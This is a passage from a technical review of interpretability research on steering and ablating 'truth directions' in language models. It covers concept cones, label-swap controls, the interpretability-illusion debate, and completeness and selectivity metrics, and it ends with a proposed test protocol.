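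### Cones of directions that switch answers

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, report some of the highest switching rates for any truth intervention. They looked for several directions that all control the verdict, using a method from earlier work on how models refuse harmful requests. A concept cone starts from k vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and contains every combination

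λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With k = 1 the cone is a single direction, and with k = 2 it is a quarter of a plane. Every direction in the cone is supposed to steer the verdict, so Yu and colleagues tested each cone on 64 random combinations.

The prompt gives a statement and asks the model to answer Yes or No. Training adjusts the vectors to lower a weighted sum of three losses:

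- The addition loss is the average of −log P(Yes) on false statements after adding the vector.
- The ablation loss is the average of −log P(No) on true statements after removing it.
- The retention loss measures how much the intervention changes the model's probabilities over 30 tokens of its replies to unrelated instructions.

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.02 on a false statement, the addition loss is 3.9, and at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.1. Yu and colleagues rule out every other token, so the model can answer only Yes or No. None of the losses rewards a direction for separating true statements from false ones, so training selects directions only for how well they steer.

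The table gives the switching rate, in percent, for cones of one to five dimensions. The paper labels its one-dimensional column as the difference in means.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
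| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The statements cover city locations, chemical symbols and classes of animals. Yu and colleagues report no test in which they left one of these domains out of training and then steered on it. They fitted new cones in each model, so their claim that the cones generalise across model architectures shows only that the method replicates. These results don't yet show whether a direction fitted on some domains steers truth judgments in others.

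### What a switching rate of 100% leaves open

Yu and colleagues define the switching rate as the share of truthful answers that become untruthful after ablation. Since they ablate on true statements, the rate counts changes from Yes to No. A model that answered No to everything after ablation would score 100%, whether the ablation had removed its information about truth or just a general tendency to answer Yes.

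The training doesn't separate these cases either. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer Yes can satisfy the addition and ablation losses. The retention loss would hardly penalise it, because instructions to summarise or rewrite a text rarely call for a Yes or No answer.

The angles between the vectors give another reason for doubt. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference in means, while the cosines of the others were around 10⁻⁹. Two random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so zeros this exact probably come from the way the procedure builds the vectors. They also have a consequence for classification. If v is at right angles to the difference in means, then

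v·μ⁺ − v·μ⁻ = 0

and true and false statements have the same average score along v. Removing v then shifts both groups equally on average, which looks more like a change in answer bias than a loss of information about truth. This holds only at the layer and token where Yu and colleagues computed the averages, whereas their ablation acts at every layer and token. The random combinations also nearly always include some of the first vector. Testing the other vectors one at a time, as classifiers and as steering directions, would show whether they can steer without classifying.

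Damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the ablation results. Yu and colleagues rejected cones whose vectors changed replies to unrelated instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, and the average in four models was only 0.026 to 0.045. They also found similar results when the answers were "true" and "false", and when they let the model use its whole vocabulary, it sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein". This is evidence against the idea that steering only makes the token "Yes" more likely, but it doesn't rule out that steering makes the model more likely to agree in general, since "Sí" also means yes.

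### Reversing what the answers mean

Changing the answer labels is one way to separate a model's judgment from the words it answers with. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) fits a direction, three quarters of the way through the network, to Yes and No verdicts on whether something is correct. It then steers with the same direction, sign and scale under three answer codes: Yes or No; A for correct and B for incorrect; and A for incorrect and B for correct.

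A push of one standard deviation raised the margin for "correct" by 2.39 under Yes/No, 1.30 under A/B and 0.46 under B/A. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels moved it by at most 0.005. If the effect under the letter codes is the sum of a part that follows the meaning and a part that favours the letter A, the meaning part is (1.30 + 0.46)/2 = 0.88 and the letter part is 0.42. If the meaning part is equally large under Yes/No, it makes up only 37% of the effect there.

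The effect of steering also depends on depth. Halfway through the network, it was 0.61 and 0.49 under the two letter codes, so almost all of it followed the meaning. At nine tenths of the depth, the effect under B/A reversed to −0.16. Yu and colleagues' interventions worked best at the last token, between 60% and 75% of the depth, where a direction could easily contain both a meaning part and a letter part.

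Swapping letters still doesn't rule out that steering makes the model more agreeable in general, because an agreeable model would choose whichever letter means "correct". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tests whether models can detect concepts that researchers add to their activations. It controls for agreement by asking the steered model 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. In a Qwen model, steering raised the rate of Yes answers on only one of them.

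That control works for a topic vector but not for a truth vector, because steering that made the claim about Australia seem true should produce a Yes. Testing a truth direction requires a different question, such as "Is this statement false?" Steering towards truth should then produce No, while steering towards agreement should produce Yes.

### A route that the model doesn't normally use

Even an intervention that passes all these tests may work through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary judgments. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a tiny network. Let x be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let

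h = (x, 0, x), margin = 2h₂ + h₃

The first number tracks truth perfectly but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is always 0. Only the third passes the truth judgment to the output.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the unused direction with the dormant one. Patching along v copies only the component along v from the true statement's run, where h = (1, 0, 1), into the false statement's run, where h = (−1, 0, −1). The difference between the two activations is (2, 0, 2), and its component along v is (1, 1, 0). The patched activation is therefore (0, 1, −1), and its margin is 2 − 1 = +1. The verdict flips to TRUE even though the third number, which normally carries it, hasn't changed. It flips because patching along v turns the difference in the first number into a change in the second.

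The direction v is also a perfect probe, because its score is x/√2. Directional ablation doesn't reveal the problem either. Removing v from the false statement's activation gives (−0.5, 0.5, −1), whose margin is 0, so the model appears to depend on v. But setting the first two numbers to zero gives (0, 0, −1), and the margin stays at −1. Only ablating the whole plane that contains the unused and dormant directions shows that the model never depended on v.

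To look for the same effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues had GPT-2 Small complete sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a shop and John then hands something to someone. The right completion is the name that appears only once, in this case Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended, on the residual stream and on the internal activations of one MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They also repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later computation can't read.

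| What they patched | Fall in the margin between the names | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

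Patching the direction in the MLP reduced the margin by almost half, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect came from its unread part. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the unread part. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it. This is somewhat reassuring for truth directions, because researchers mostly steer them in the residual stream.

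### The reply, and where the exchange stands

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for an illusion also rejects genuine routes. In the tiny network, the third number's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that the second part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the genuine route would count as illusory.

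The 20% figure holds only if the readable part is left at its shorter length. Calculated the same way, the misleading direction v keeps 40%. If both readable parts are scaled to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, both have the full effect. Either way, the test fails to identify the real route in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, since rotating its coordinates lets v serve as the third number. But they argue that such a rotation in a real model would have to mix components that have different functions.

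Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues also disagree about the evidence from real models. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so three that each cut the margin by about half would together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other facts. They would regard well-supported cases as discoveries about a model's hidden causal structure, not as illusions.

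More recent work has broadened the problem, which still has no agreed name. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those that arise naturally, which can activate hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases with a known mechanism, so researchers can check whether a detector catches interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism.

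Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, treat the illusion as a special case. They prove that, under certain conditions, a linear map can join a direction that sorts inputs by one feature to a direction that steers something unrelated. In Pythia-1B, they used the gender of a sentence's subject to control whether the next verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a two-dimensional subspace that controlled whether the model carried the one in sums, though ablating it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Both examples are in the residual stream, so successful steering in the residual stream doesn't guarantee a genuine route. However, their maps are more flexible than a single steering vector, and they only speculate that ordinary probes could have the same problem.

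*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing a trained direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation, which requires no training and shows what the network itself produces at that point. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input. In a second set of test sentences, a trained direction at one word had 49% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the whole activation there had at most 4%. Changing only the training objective, so that it targeted the natural effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones, removed most of the excess.

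The addition and ablation losses for truth cones also keep falling as the effects grow, so the same comparison would be useful there. But Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching, and they say their numbers don't apply to steering or ablation. The comparison also misses some illusions, such as the one in the tiny network, where patching along v has exactly the same effect as patching everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that the comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces but doesn't determine whether the rest is an illusion.

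### Completeness and selectivity

A researcher can also check what the intervention did to the activation before looking at the answer. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) require an intervention to be complete, meaning it fully changes the property it targets, and selective, meaning it leaves other properties alone. They measure both with validation probes, which are fitted on different data from the probes used to intervene. This matters because steering along a probe's direction always raises that probe's own score.

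For a push towards "true", completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's probabilities and complete certainty, so if the probe gives "true" 0.9 after the push, completeness is 0.9. For an ablation, the target is an even split, and the distance from it is doubled when there are two possible values. If the probe still gives "true" 0.9 after an ablation, the distance from 0.5 is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity measures, on a similar scale, how little the probabilities for other properties change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so a high value on one can't make up for a low value on the other.

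Canby and colleagues tested these measures on BERT, using sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The interventions were meant to change whether the subject is treated as singular or plural, without affecting the number of the noun just before the gap. The table gives results for the final layer.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
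| Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Linear, removes the property | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43–0.46 |

Removing grammatical number worked badly even with the same classifiers used by the best method for changing its value. Part of the reason may be that the subject of a real sentence is always singular or plural, so removing number produces activations unlike any the validation probes were fitted on. Ablating truth could have the same problem, since a plain factual statement is normally true or false. The nonlinear methods were more reliable than the linear one in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, so linear truth steering may also be less reliable in middle layers. These results come from one small model and one grammatical property.

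Selective steering of truth should leave other properties unchanged, including the upcoming answer word, whether the statement contains a negation, and how likely its wording is. If steering changes the output of a validation probe for truth but not of one for the answer word, the effect would be hard to explain as a bias towards Yes. Yu and colleagues' retention loss is related to selectivity, but it compares replies to unrelated instructions and doesn't check any of these properties.

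### A test protocol

The table pairs each test with the rival explanation it addresses and names published experiments that ran at least part of it.

| Test | Rival explanation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the answer labels or assign them at random | The push favours a word | *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*; *The Truth Was Never Gone* (random letters) |
| Use negated statements, and ask whether a statement is false | The push favours likely text or general agreement | Tiwari and colleagues (negated statements only) |
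| Compare with random directions of equal length | Any push of this size would change the answer | *The Confidence Manifold*; *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* |
| Try several strengths | A strong push damages the computation | Li and colleagues; *How Context Shapes Truth* |
| Add, subtract and remove the direction | The push only changes confidence, or the model doesn't need the direction | Marks and Tegmark (adding and subtracting); Yu and colleagues (adding and removing) |
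| Freeze the direction, layer and strength, and test many new domains | The direction works only where the researcher fitted it | Marks and Tegmark (one new domain); Li and colleagues (three benchmarks, ready-made answers) |
| Push on a premise and check what follows from it | The push changes only the answer | Schouten and colleagues (probe scores, not answers) |

Ablating a single direction can make an unused route look necessary, as the tiny network shows, so a researcher should also ablate the plane around that direction and compare steering with patching the whole activation. Testing a range of strengths helps only if the results at every strength are reported. In one series in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the share of truthful answers rose as steering got stronger, then fell back to 43% at the strongest setting, which the paper attributes to general degradation.

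The test of entailed conclusions comes closest to the definition of a truth judgment. Suppose a researcher steers "The city of Chicago is in Canada" towards truth, changing only the activations of that sentence, and then asks without steering, "Is Chicago in the United States?" If the model takes the first sentence to be true, it should answer No. A lingering bias towards Yes, or towards agreement, would make it answer Yes. Yu and colleagues add or remove a direction at every token, which can't provide this test because it also changes the activations for the question.

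None of these experiments followed the whole protocol. Marks and Tegmark report the clearest shift of verdicts in a new domain, but they used fixed TRUE and FALSE labels and affirmative translation statements, and they asked no entailed questions. Repeating their experiment with reversed letter codes would test the most obvious alternative explanation, that steering biases the model towards the word TRUE.
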